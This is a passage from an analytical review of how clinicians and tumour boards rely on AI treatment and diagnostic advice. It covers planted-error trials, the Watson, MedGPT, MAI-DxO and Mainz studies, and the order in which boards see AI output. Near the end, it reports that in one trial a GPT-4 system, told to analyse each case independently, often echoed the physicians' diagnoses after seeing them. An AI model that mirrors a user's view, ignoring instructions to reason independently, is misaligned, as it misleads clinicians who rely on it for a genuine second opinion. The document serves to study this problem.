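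*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live clinics, reports a contrary result. It tested a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. If the physicians had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without the chatbot. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale. The comparison would miss a few physicians following a few wrong assessments, however, because it tests for systematic differences and does not separate right advice from wrong.

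### Experiments with planted errors

The best-known early figures come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

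| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they exceed the harm from the wrong suggestions because right suggestions also helped the radiologists. In the 100-case example, the clinician is right in 75% of cases without advice, 87.5% when the AI is right and 45% when it is wrong. Of the 42.5-point gap between right and wrong advice, 30 points are harm from wrong advice and 12.5 are benefit from right advice. Dratsch and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the harm from the benefit. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that nothing depended on the readings. The study is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead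 even experienced specialists, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

In a newer mammography experiment from the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Missing these cancers is the same kind of error of omission that clinicians made when prescribing software failed to warn them.

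In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran the first trial to plant errors in a language model's advice to AI-trained physicians (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

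The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. The score therefore measures the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer.

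| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss in the affected cases may have been larger than 14.0 points. If the averages cover all six vignettes and the harm was confined to the three with errors, the loss in those three was about 28 points. The result also includes physicians who never opened the recommendations, which makes the measured loss smaller.

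The trial does not yield an over-reliance rate, because nobody recorded the physicians' answers before they saw the advice. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether using a model that is wrong half the time is worse than using none. All 44 physicians had completed the training, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped. The 14-point drop does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning cue helps.

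### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this automation bias, arguing that wrong information from any source would lower physicians' scores. A mistaken letter from a respected colleague might have lowered them by the same 14 points. If so, the trial would show only that people reason badly from bad information.

The objection is sound as far as the trial's design goes, because both groups received advice from the same source. A third group could settle the matter if it received the same recommendations, word for word and with the same three errors, but attributed to an experienced colleague. If this group did as badly as the ChatGPT group, the harm would come from the wrong content. If the ChatGPT group did worse, the difference would be due to trust in the machine. A fourth group without any advice would show how physicians perform unaided.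 Each group would need more than 22 participants, because the confidence interval in the original trial extends almost six points either way, and the difference between two sources of advice could easily be smaller than that.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with chest X-rays. 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

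Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and labelling it as AI advice made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but it influenced their diagnoses no less. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Of the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, but this experiment also had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many.

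These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but they come from X-rays and short notes written by people. They may not hold for a language model, which can produce a page of fluent argument for a wrong treatment. Labels on the advice may also matter more in other circumstances. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it more highly when they believed an AI had given it.

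The remedy for over-reliance depends on whether a board trusts the AI in particular or would follow the same advice from anyone. If people follow wrong advice from colleagues just as readily, reminding the board that its assistant is "only a machine" is unlikely to help. It would be more useful to have someone check the facts behind the advice, whoever gave it. Unlike a colleague, an AI assistant can comment on every patient at every meeting, and if several hospitals use the same model, they may all receive the same wrong recommendation.

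### Evidence from oncologists and whole boards

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a tumour board's work. Thirty-two physicians chose between two treatments, labelled only "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Half of the physicians were residents in internal medicine. The other half worked in haematology and oncology, but only three had finished their training.

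The physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red, and made a choice. They then saw an AI model's prediction for the individual patient and chose again. Finally, they learned how well the model's training data represented such patients and chose a third time. Studies of over-reliance should record answers both before and after the advice, as this one did.

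When the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment, 66% of physicians switched to the blue one in one scenario, and 88% did in another, where the model also predicted more side effects from red. Most of these physicians switched before they knew anything about the model's quality. In a third scenario, 72% switched to blue, although neither the trial nor the model's training data included patients like the one described. When they learned that the training data included no such patients, only three of the 32 physicians changed their choice again.

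Hussain and colleagues see a tendency towards automation bias in this. They may be right, but the study had no correct answers, so we can't tell which switches were errors. In the first two scenarios, the model's training data represented the patient well, and preferring a prediction for this patient to a trial's average could be good judgement. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the predictions seem more relevant. The third scenario is more worrying, because the physicians had been told of a specific reason to doubt the model but mostly kept the choice it had led them to. However, the trial did not apply to that patient either, and the physicians had to choose one of the two treatments. They could not ask for more information or consult a colleague, both of which are possible at a tumour board.

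Studies of real boards mostly measure concordance, as *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (2026) does. Such studies cannot show what a board would do if the AI gave it a wrong recommendation. The problem extends beyond oncology. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on AI decision support, found that most studies measured clinicians' performance with AI, while far fewer measured their decisions to agree or disagree with it. Only five measured performance, decisions and attitudes such as trust together.

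No published experiment appears to have given a whole tumour board deliberately wrong AI advice and compared its decisions with and without that advice. Nor does any seem to have measured over-reliance among experienced oncologists choosing treatments in cases with a known right answer. The over-reliance rates from studies of skin lesions, ear images and tissue samples cannot substitute for such experiments, because the clinicians in those studies worked alone and mostly had to recognise something in a picture.

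Discussion could make a board safer than its members are individually, as it did in the 71.8 Gy case. It could also make matters worse if each member assumes that someone else has checked the AI's summary, or if a member with doubts does not speak up. No one has measured which happens more often.

A study could measure over-reliance with past or simulated cases, so that no patient is at risk. Each member would privately write down a treatment before seeing the AI's advice, after seeing it, and again after the discussion. The advice would contain a planted error in perhaps one case in five. The second set of answers would show how many members the advice had misled, and the third would show whether their colleagues had corrected them or adopted the same error. Some boards should receive the same wrong proposals from a "referring doctor" and others no proposals, which would also answer Zwaan,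 Rodman and Shimizu. The researchers would need many boards, because 100 decisions by one board mostly reflect the habits of the same dozen people.

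## Deciding how much weight the AI's advice deserves

A board that guards only against wrong advice can reject correct advice, which also harms patients. In the 100-case example, more scepticism might have saved some of the six correct answers the clinician gave up, but it might also have added to the ten errors the clinician kept despite good advice. It would be more useful to know when the AI is likely to be right in a disagreement.

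### The argument for deferring to the AI

If an assistant chooses the right treatment more often than the board does, a board that always followed it would do better on average than one that always kept its own plan. The board can do better still by overriding the assistant in some cases, but only if the board is right more often than the assistant in those cases.

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this reasoning to medicine as a whole in an essay for *JAMA*. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030, and they think physicians who correct it are likely to make its results worse. They rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved the results when the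 people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

The essay offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found it, and it is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, in which physicians who regularly use AI lose the skills they need to check it.

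The first explanation fits the dermatologists who accepted only 10% of the AI's useful corrections. It fits the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment less well, because they were swayed as much by supposed AI advice as by a colleague's.

Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. This is a reason to check which studies the essay counts, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) points out that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay's own evidence includes GPT-4's score of 92% without a physician, and GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

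They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. So the argument holds only for tasks at which AI alone has proved better. The Split study comes closest to showing this for tumour board decisions, but the model's lead over the board was small and uncertain on treatment grades alone.

### The MedGPT Clinical Explorer study

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a Chinese system that writes treatment strategies for difficult lung cancer cases. The system lists several possible treatments, the conditions for each, and what to do if a test result changes the assessment. One example concerned a 68-year-old with a suspected recurrence after surgery, who also had interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lungs)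 and needed continuous oxygen. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, with the intensity depending on whether a tissue sample confirmed the recurrence and how much the lungs could tolerate. The fallback was palliative radiotherapy or supportive care.

In the main experiment, 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine of 40 real cases, for a total of 2,250 plans. For three cases, they saw only the case summary. For another three, they also received reference material that GPT-5.4 had produced by retrieval from the system's knowledge base, and for the remaining three, they received the system's own report.

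Twenty senior specialists had drawn up six requirements per case, covering the clinical problem, the treatment goal, missing information that could change the plan, the candidate treatments, the safety limits and the arrangements for reassessment. Three AI models graded how fully each plan met them:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

A plan earns 0, 1 or 2 points for each requirement. Reassessment has a weight of 2, and the other five requirements each have a weight of 3. If all six apply, a plan that completely fails one of those five loses 17.6 points out of 100.

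| Who wrote the plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with the case summary only | 53.4 |
| Physicians with retrieved reference material | 61.1 |
| Physicians with MedGPT Clinical Explorer | 66.3 |
| MedGPT Clinical Explorer alone, in the physicians' format | About 85 |

The system raised physicians' scores by 12.9 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 14.6), or about three-quarters of one requirement per case. Retrieved material alone accounted for 7.7 of those points. On the same cases, the system's own plans were slightly shorter than those written by physicians who had its help, and scored 19.1 points higher on average. Its help had therefore closed only about 40% of the gap between the physicians' unaided scores and the system's.

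The physicians wrote a lower-scoring plan than the one in front of them, which suggests under-reliance, but the study did not record which parts of the report they read, adopted or rejected. Some may have dismissed good advice. Others may have left out steps they considered too obvious to write down, such as repeating a scan if the patient gets worse. Both kinds of omission lose the same points, because the score measures whether a plan states everything the experts listed, not whether the patient would have received the right treatment.

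The graders may also have missed omissions. To check, the researchers deleted required content from 36 texts and had physicians review the deletions. If the graders had given full marks for that content before and none afterwards, each score would have dropped by 12 to 18 points. The average drop was 0.7 points, and 15 of the 36 scores went up. Plans that scored higher did tend to get better ratings from two thoracic surgeons (a correlation of 0.67), so the score has some clinical meaning, but it is too imprecise to show whether physicians should have deferred to the system.

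Even if one accepts the score, the result doesn't apply to AI in general. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 53 and 74 on the same 40 cases, depending on the model and the grader, which is roughly what the physicians scored. The system's full-length reports scored 95 to 98 in that comparison. The 19-point lead is therefore not a reason for a hospital to trust a general-purpose chatbot.

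The physicians worked alone and offline from fixed summaries, and nobody compared them with a tumour board. The researchers chose difficult cases, all of which had already been used in some way to develop or evaluate the system. Nine of the authors work for Medlinker, the company that makes it. According to the paper, independent clinicians developed the scoring and did the blinded assessments, but one Medlinker employee was among the five people who analysed the data and drafted the paper. The study is good evidence that the system helps individual physicians write more complete plans. Finding out whether those plans are better for patients would require a trial in which patients are treated.

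### Microsoft's study in Science

The most striking recent figures in favour of AI come from diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in *Science*; it also presented the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of experts to choose questions about the patient and tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

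EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The study tested diagnosis and did not measure the quality of treatment. Diagnosis is mostly finished by the time a tumour board meets, because the pathologist has usually identified the cancer already. It is also easier to score than treatment, because each case has one expected answer. Two treatments can both be reasonable for the same patient, and the choice may depend on what that patient is willing to go through.

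The comparison with physicians depends a good deal on what they were allowed to use. Textbooks and online references raised their score on the complex cases from 22% to 36%, so the AI scored a little over twice as high as they did instead of nearly four times. A tumour board also has a radiologist, a pathologist and several other specialists, and Microsoft did not test any teams. The AI might still have outscored a team, but probably by less.

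An earlier study in *Science* has the same limits. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, and physicians did so in 55%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praised the paper but noted that it tested second opinions on diagnosis, not real-time decisions or patient management.

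### What written cases leave out

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, objects that the best-known successes of medical AI come from text-only tests without real patients. It argues that AI handles implicit knowledge, unusual cases and value judgements poorly. It accepts that AI can work alone on low-risk, high-volume tasks, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but not on high-stakes treatment decisions.

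At a tumour board, the AI often doesn't know how frail the patient is. The file may give a good performance status from two months ago, while the surgeon saw the patient stop twice on the way from the waiting room yesterday. The AI may also not know how often the hospital performs a given operation. An operation that is the best choice where a surgeon performs it every week may be a poor one where the team does it twice a year, and national guidelines don't include each hospital's numbers.

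These facts give the board an advantage only if someone mentions them. Often only one or two people at the meeting have met the patient, and the others rely on the same file as the AI. Most of these facts can also go into the file. If a nurse records how far the patient can walk and the prompt states how often the hospital performs the operation, the AI can take both into account. The objection therefore supports writing better summaries as much as it supports trusting the board.

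The right plan depends partly on what the patient wants. A singer with throat cancer might accept a higher risk of recurrence to keep her voice. Neither the AI nor the board can learn this from her scans, so a recommendation from either is incomplete until someone has asked her.

Reference answers have a related weakness. In Wang and colleagues' lung cancer study, the 20 specialists wrote their requirements from fixed written material, and the 250 physicians received only a case summary and whatever assistance went with it, so no physician could earn points for noticing something about the patient that nobody had written down. A fair comparison requires giving everyone the same information, but this removes a treating clinician's main advantage, so such a study can't show how much that advantage is worth.

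### Who is more likely to be right in a disagreement

Suppose there are two possible treatments, one of which is right. The AI chooses correctly in 85% of cases and the board in 80%, and their errors are independent. These are invented figures. In 100 cases:

- both are right in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68
- only the AI is right in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17
- only the board is right in 0.15 × 0.80 = 12
- both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3

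The board and the AI disagree in 17 + 12 = 29 cases, and the AI is right in 17 of those, or 59%. If the board knows nothing else about the case, it should lean slightly towards the AI. If it always kept its own plan, five more patients would miss the right treatment than if it always followed the AI.

Now suppose the AI lacks a key fact, such as an earlier course of radiotherapy, and its accuracy in cases of this kind is only 60%. The AI alone is then right in 12 cases and the board alone in 32, so the AI is right in 27% of the disagreements. The board can also lack key knowledge. If nobody present knows a rare mutation well and the board's accuracy falls to 60%, while the AI has the relevant papers and stays at 85%, the AI is right in 79% of the disagreements.

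| AI's accuracy | Board's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | AI right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 29 | 59% |
| 60% (AI lacks a key fact) | 80% | 44 | 27% |
| 85% | 60% (board lacks a key fact) | 43 | 79% |

The five-point difference in average accuracy matters much less here than who has the decisive fact. The AI's average can also be high even if it does much worse in cases where it lacks such a fact. For example, if it lacks one in 10% of cases and is right in 60% of those, it can still reach 85% overall by being right in about 88% of the rest.

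A hospital would have to estimate these accuracies itself, by testing the whole tool on the kind of patient in question. Good scores for the separate parts are not enough. *Beyond autonomy* describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers combined the best available AI agent for each step of a diagnosis. The combination was right in 67.7% of cases, while a system with weaker but better-matched agents was right in 77.4%.

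The errors may not be independent either, because some cases are hard for both the AI and the board. Suppose the AI is still right in 85% of cases and the board in 80%, but both are wrong in ten cases out of 100 instead of three. They then disagree in only 15 cases, and the AI is right in ten of them (67%). Agreement becomes less reassuring, because ten of the 85 agreed plans are wrong (12%), compared with three of 71 (4%) when errors are independent. With more than two treatments to choose from, the AI and the board can also disagree and both be wrong.

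### Questions for the board when it disagrees with the tool

The calculation suggests that the board should first look for the missing fact and only then, if at all, debate how much to trust AI in general. Four questions cover most of this search.

1. What did the tool use that the board had not considered? It may be a recent guideline, an old scan or a mutation that nobody discussed. Someone should open the source and confirm it. If the board can find no such fact, the AI's plan has little beyond its average accuracy to support it.
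2. What does the board know that the tool did not receive? The answer should be a specific fact that would change the plan. "We know this patient" is not enough, because it would justify overriding any advice.
3. Which mistake would do more harm, and could the clinicians still correct it?
4. Could a test settle the matter before treatment starts?

If the board thinks it disagrees with the AI because the model lacked a fact, it can often check this by adding the fact and running the case again. This works best in a new session with the board's preferred plan left out, since a model may simply repeat an opinion included in the prompt. If the recommendation changes to match the board's, the missing fact probably explains the disagreement. If it stays the same, the board needs a better reason to override it, or a reason to think the model has misjudged the fact.

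Wang and colleagues ran their system on 48 versions of 16 cases, changing a safety constraint, a key finding or the order of treatment in 32 of them. Only 13 of the resulting strategies met every requirement, 12 had at least one clear gap, and the other 23 needed a clinician's review. AI models graded the strategies, and physicians often disagreed with them on individual requirements, so the exact counts are uncertain. The results are still a reason not to assume that a tool will adjust its plan correctly once it has the right information.

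The answer to the third question can reverse a choice based on probability alone. In the 29 disagreements of the first example, always following the AI produces 12 wrong plans and always following the board produces 17. If the AI's mistakes do more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the board's (17 ÷ 12), following the board is better even though it is wrong more often. When the AI lacks a key fact, following it produces 32 wrong plans and following the board produces 12. Following the AI is then better only if its mistakes do less than three-eighths as much harm as the board's (12 ÷ 32).

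For the woman with stage IIIA lung cancer, the AI proposes a standard radiotherapy plan, but the board wants one that spares the tissue treated in 2013. On the first question, the AI offers nothing the board lacks. On the second, the radiation oncologist has the old treatment record, which the AI never received. On the third, a standard plan could injure her lung permanently. The sparing plan also carries a serious risk, because it might deliver too little radiation to part of the tumour, so the oncologist should calculate both doses before anyone decides. The board has good reason to override the AI.

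The same questions would have supported following the AI's advice in the head and neck board's case, because accepting its point about the missing follow-up required only one examination. But following the Aachen model's frequent recommendations for more tests would have delayed treatment for some patients.

At a disagreement rate of 29%, a board that discusses 30 patients a week would have about nine disagreements to resolve, with about three minutes for each. Someone should go through them before the meeting and set aside those where either plan would be acceptable. The board's time is better spent on the two or three where a wrong choice could cause lasting harm.

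## Choosing when the board sees the AI's answer

The questions for resolving a disagreement help only if the board has its own plan to compare with the AI's. If the AI's proposal is on the screen when the discussion opens (AI-first), nobody can tell afterwards what the board would have decided without it. Showing the proposal after the board has formed a view (board-first) avoids this, but it takes meeting time, and people who have just agreed on a plan may not want to reopen it.

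### Four arrangements

| Who sees the AI's output, and when | Main gain | Time cost | Anchoring risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The presenter, before the meeting | Gaps come to light while there is still time to fill them | Some preparation for each case, none in the meeting | Hidden, because the presenter may build the case around the AI's plan |
| Everyone, at the start | The whole discussion can use the AI's points | Lowest | Highest |
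| Everyone, after a provisional decision | The board keeps its own view, and the record shows what the AI changed | A few minutes per case in the meeting | Low for the AI's plan, but the board may cling to its own |
| Everyone, but only when the AI disagrees | Time goes to the cases where the AI could change something | A few minutes for each disagreement, and someone has to compare every case | Low at first, but members may take silence as approval |

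The presenter benefits most from the AI's case summary and a list of missing information. Yim and colleagues found that clinicians gave AI case summaries average ratings of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5, depending on the institution, but gave AI treatment recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6. A presenter who also reads the recommendation may stress the facts that support it, and the AI's answer would then influence the other members before they form their own views, without their knowing it. Withholding the recommendation at this stage is safer.

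Advice that everyone sees can substantially change a board's decisions. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a study of breast cancer boards and OncoDoc2, a program that applies guidelines. The boards' decisions matched the program's in 72.9% of cases without it and 93.4% with it. Closer agreement is a benefit if the program's guideline is current and suits the patients, but if the guideline is out of date, boards are more likely to repeat its errors.

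Showing the board only the cases where the AI disagrees saves time, but how much depends on what counts as a disagreement. *Stage II colon cancer* (Birsin, Jeral and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-5 with a board's past decisions for 179 patients after surgery. The options were observation, chemotherapy with a fluoropyrimidine alone, and a stronger combination that includes oxaliplatin. The model and the board agreed in 70.4% of cases, so the board would have had 53 disagreements to discuss. It would have had 16 if only disagreements about whether to give chemotherapy at all had counted.

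In most of these disagreements, the model proposed more intensive treatment than the board. A board that saw only the disagreements would mostly see arguments for treating more, and rarely see the cases in which the AI also advised holding back. Over a year this could push the board towards more chemotherapy, even if each discussion seemed reasonable. The problem may not be limited to colon cancer. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) cites a study of gynaecological cancers in which the AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than the board, whose members more often considered quality of life.

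This arrangement also hides mistakes that the board and the AI share, and getting no response from the tool may reassure members as much as explicit agreement would.

### Watson and 1,000 decisions in Bangalore

The largest board-first study in real meetings used Watson for Oncology, the IBM product that hospitals later abandoned. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a conference abstract from 2019, describe patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer whom a board in Bangalore discussed between 2016 and 2018. The board made its decision, looked at Watson's recommendations and the evidence for them, and then reconsidered. It changed 136 of the 1,000 decisions (13.6%) and gave these reasons:

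| Reason for the change | Share of changes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Watson supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment | 55% | 75 |
| Watson offered a better personalised alternative | 30% | 41 |
| New insights from the patient's genetic and other data, and from evolving clinical experience | 15% | 20 |

The first reason is the most convincing because anyone can check whether a newer treatment exists and what the trials found. "Better personalised" is less convincing because it is the board's opinion of its own new decision.

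Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but they report no test of whether the changes were improvements. The people who changed the decisions also supplied the reasons, and the abstract mentions no results for patients and no outside experts who graded the decisions before and after.

Some changes may have come from the second look rather than from Watson. Targeted Oncology's *Computer program achieves high concordance in tumor board test* reports that in the hospital's earlier breast cancer study, when the board reviewed cases again without Watson's advice, it changed 63% of the decisions that had differed from Watson's. New treatments had appeared between the two reviews, so a second look a few minutes after the first should change far fewer decisions. Finding out how many would require the board to discuss some cases twice without any AI.

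Changing a decision after consulting a system does not always improve it. The review *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a guideline-based program by Bouaud and colleagues. When board members changed a decision after using it, the new decision was better in 75% of cases. If the same share applied in Bangalore, 34 of the 136 changes would have brought no improvement or made the plan worse.

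The abstract also reports 92% agreement between Watson and the board overall, but the rates it gives for each cancer average only about 90%. At 92% agreement, Watson and the board would have disagreed on just 80 cases, yet the board changed 136 decisions. The researchers probably measured agreement after the board had reconsidered, in which case the figure partly reflects Watson's influence.

IBM had a clear interest in the result. The abstract lists one author's affiliation as "Retired IBM Research", but ASCO's disclosure page shows no relationships for any of the seven authors. Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies* says the study was one of 22 that IBM Watson Health presented at that year's ASCO meeting. The company's chief medical officer for oncology told the outlet that physicians had found Watson's information "so compelling" that they changed their decisions.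 IBM Watson Health was also the source for *AI in Clinical Decision Making*, a fact sheet from the European trade association COCIR, which states that the study "aimed at proving" the promise of such systems. IBM's interest doesn't make the 136 changes wrong, but it is a good reason to want them assessed independently.

### Two small models in Mainz

The head and neck board in Mainz, Germany, where an AI flagged a missing examination, used the same order with language models. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the researchers gave two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, the registration forms of the board's 17 patients. Both models ran on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. The researchers instructed the models to follow German guidelines first and European ones second, but did not give them the guidelines' text.

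The ethics committee of the state medical association set two conditions. The models could improve the board's decision but not be the main influence on it, so the board had to decide first. The board could then change its recommendation only if a model's answer included a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged. Members did not know in advance which patients the models had processed, so they had no reason to discuss those cases less carefully in the hope that the AI would catch mistakes.

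The missing examination led to the board's only substantive change (6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 29%). It concerned a second abnormality on a staging CT, which gemma-3-12b pointed out. The interval includes Bangalore's 13.6%, so the studies do not show that Watson changed more decisions than the newer models. The ethics committee's second condition probably also kept the number down, since the Mainz board, unlike Bangalore's, could not adopt a treatment simply because it preferred the AI's suggestion.

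After each case, board members rated the models' answers. Not every member rated every answer, so the percentages in the table are percentages of ratings, not of patients.

| | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Could improve the board's decision | 28 of 93 (30%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |
| Potentially hazardous to the patient | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |

Only one of the AI's answers led to a changed decision, but members saw potential for improvement in far more. A hospital may therefore judge the AI to be much more useful if it asks board members whether the AI was helpful than if it counts changed decisions.

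The hazard ratings are high, and the comments explain some of them. The models recommended treatment after surgery for patients without risk factors and omitted it for patients who had them. They treated a biopsy as the surgical removal of a tumour. They sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents. For seven patients, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear recommendation and suggested more examinations, often a PET-CT scan. Larger models with access to the guidelines should do better, so these rates do not apply to every assistant. But a hospital that chooses a small local model to protect patients' data should expect such errors and has a particularly strong reason to let the board decide first.

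Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including the time both models took to run. In Mainz, a doctor already checks every registration before the meeting, so the researchers estimate that only a few of those minutes were extra. Discussing the models' answers took another few minutes per case. At three minutes each, a board with 30 patients would need an extra hour and a half to discuss them all.

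The most useful thing either model did in Mainz was to notice a missing examination, and this did not depend on the board discussing the case first. If the presenter had been told a week earlier, the hospital might have had the result by the time the board met. This supports sending any gaps the AI finds in the record to the presenter early and showing its treatment proposals to the board only after the board has discussed the case.

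A third study in live meetings reports a similar rate of change. A language model's input refined 10.3% of a general oncology board's final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, according to a review by Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. The reviewers still consider the evidence insufficient to show that AI improves boards' decisions.

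### A trial that compared the two orders

None of these studies compared board-first with AI-first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six diagnostic vignettes. For each vignette, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

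The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of two groups. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use a specially prompted version of GPT-4 from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read its analysis and decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the system could also produce a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised each one.

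| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for the mix of cases and physicians, AI-first scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call actionable decisions, it scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. AI-first was also about a minute faster per case, but that difference was not statistically significant.

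The paper gives two scores for the AI alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The 87% is an average, while the 90% evidently comes from the median of 89.5% given in the discussion. The physicians' scores in the table are averages, so they should be compared with the 87%. By that measure, the AI scored two points higher than the AI-first group, not five. The AI's average comes from only 30 answers, and the trial found no significant difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it.

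The 75% for conventional resources is the average of the AI-second physicians' first answers, before they saw the AI's, rather than the result of a separate group. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain they would have made by reconsidering the case without the AI, the same problem as in Bangalore. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians improved their actionable decisions in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12.

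The trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, with the physicians' answers influencing the AI's. The prompt told the system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the system often failed to do so. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses.

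| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's diagnoses on the AI's list | 1 of 29 (3%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| All of the physician's next steps on the AI's list | 7 of 29 (24%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

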